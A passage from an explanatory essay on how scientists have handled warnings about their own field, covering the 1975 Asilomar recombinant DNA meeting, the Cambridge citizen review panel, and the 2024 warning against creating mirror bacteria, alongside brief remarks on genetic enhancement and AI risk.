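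A halt would not remove every objection to genetic enhancement. Many countries forbid changing genes that children inherit, and a Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Critics also worry about side effects that last for generations, wealthy parents buying advantages for their children, and a revival of eugenics. It isn't clear that smarter people would make AI safer, since they could also build dangerous systems sooner. Hinton and LeCun are both brilliant, yet they disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

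Genetic selection has little to do with epidemics, so this kind of biotechnology could grow without adding much to the risk that biosecurity experts fear. Speeding up biology as a whole is harder to justify. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered pandemics, using forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The expected benefits are clearly larger if we ignore the small chance that civilisation ends. If we include it, whether the benefits are still larger depends on how much we value the distant future and whether we believe the experts or the superforecasters.

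### Have biologists settled disputes about their own field?

Biologists have twice publicly warned about their own research. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the resulting organisms might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US government based its 1976 guidelines on their advice.

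Their authority settled the question fairly well among scientists, but much less for everyone else. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause, although some at the meeting, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, opposed strict rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study it. The panel heard scientists from both sides for months and then let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, much as Lackey thinks a jury should use its experts. Agreement among scientists has not ended later disputes about genetic engineering. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of the American scientists it surveyed thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public.

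The forecasts of danger at Asilomar proved too high for ordinary research. Laboratories did far more of these experiments over the following decades without causing a known epidemic, and the government relaxed its rules within a few years. The precautions may have prevented some accidents, but they can't explain why the record stayed good after officials loosened them. Berg and his colleagues gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how overconfident they were, if at all. Pausing for several months was also a small sacrifice for the chance to find out more.

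The biologists paid much less attention to deliberate harm. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was setting up a huge secret programme to develop weapons with the new techniques. The biologists had good reason to know how their own laboratories worked, but no special knowledge of what a government might do in secret.

The second warning was about mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules have a left-handed or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. No one had made any, and the scientists thought it would take at least ten years. They asked researchers not to try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

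This warning deserves attention by Goldman's criteria. Some of the scientists who wrote it, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells, so they were arguing against their own interests. The group came from several fields, including immunology and ecology, which makes shared bias less likely. But the warning is based on theory, and other researchers have questioned how dangerous mirror bacteria would be and whether restrictions might hold back useful work on mirror-image medicines, which the group wanted to continue.

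Only a disaster could prove the warning right, and if everyone follows the advice, nobody will learn whether it was necessary. The date is also uncertain, because ten years was an estimate of how long the remaining research would take, and AI companies are trying to make biological research much faster.
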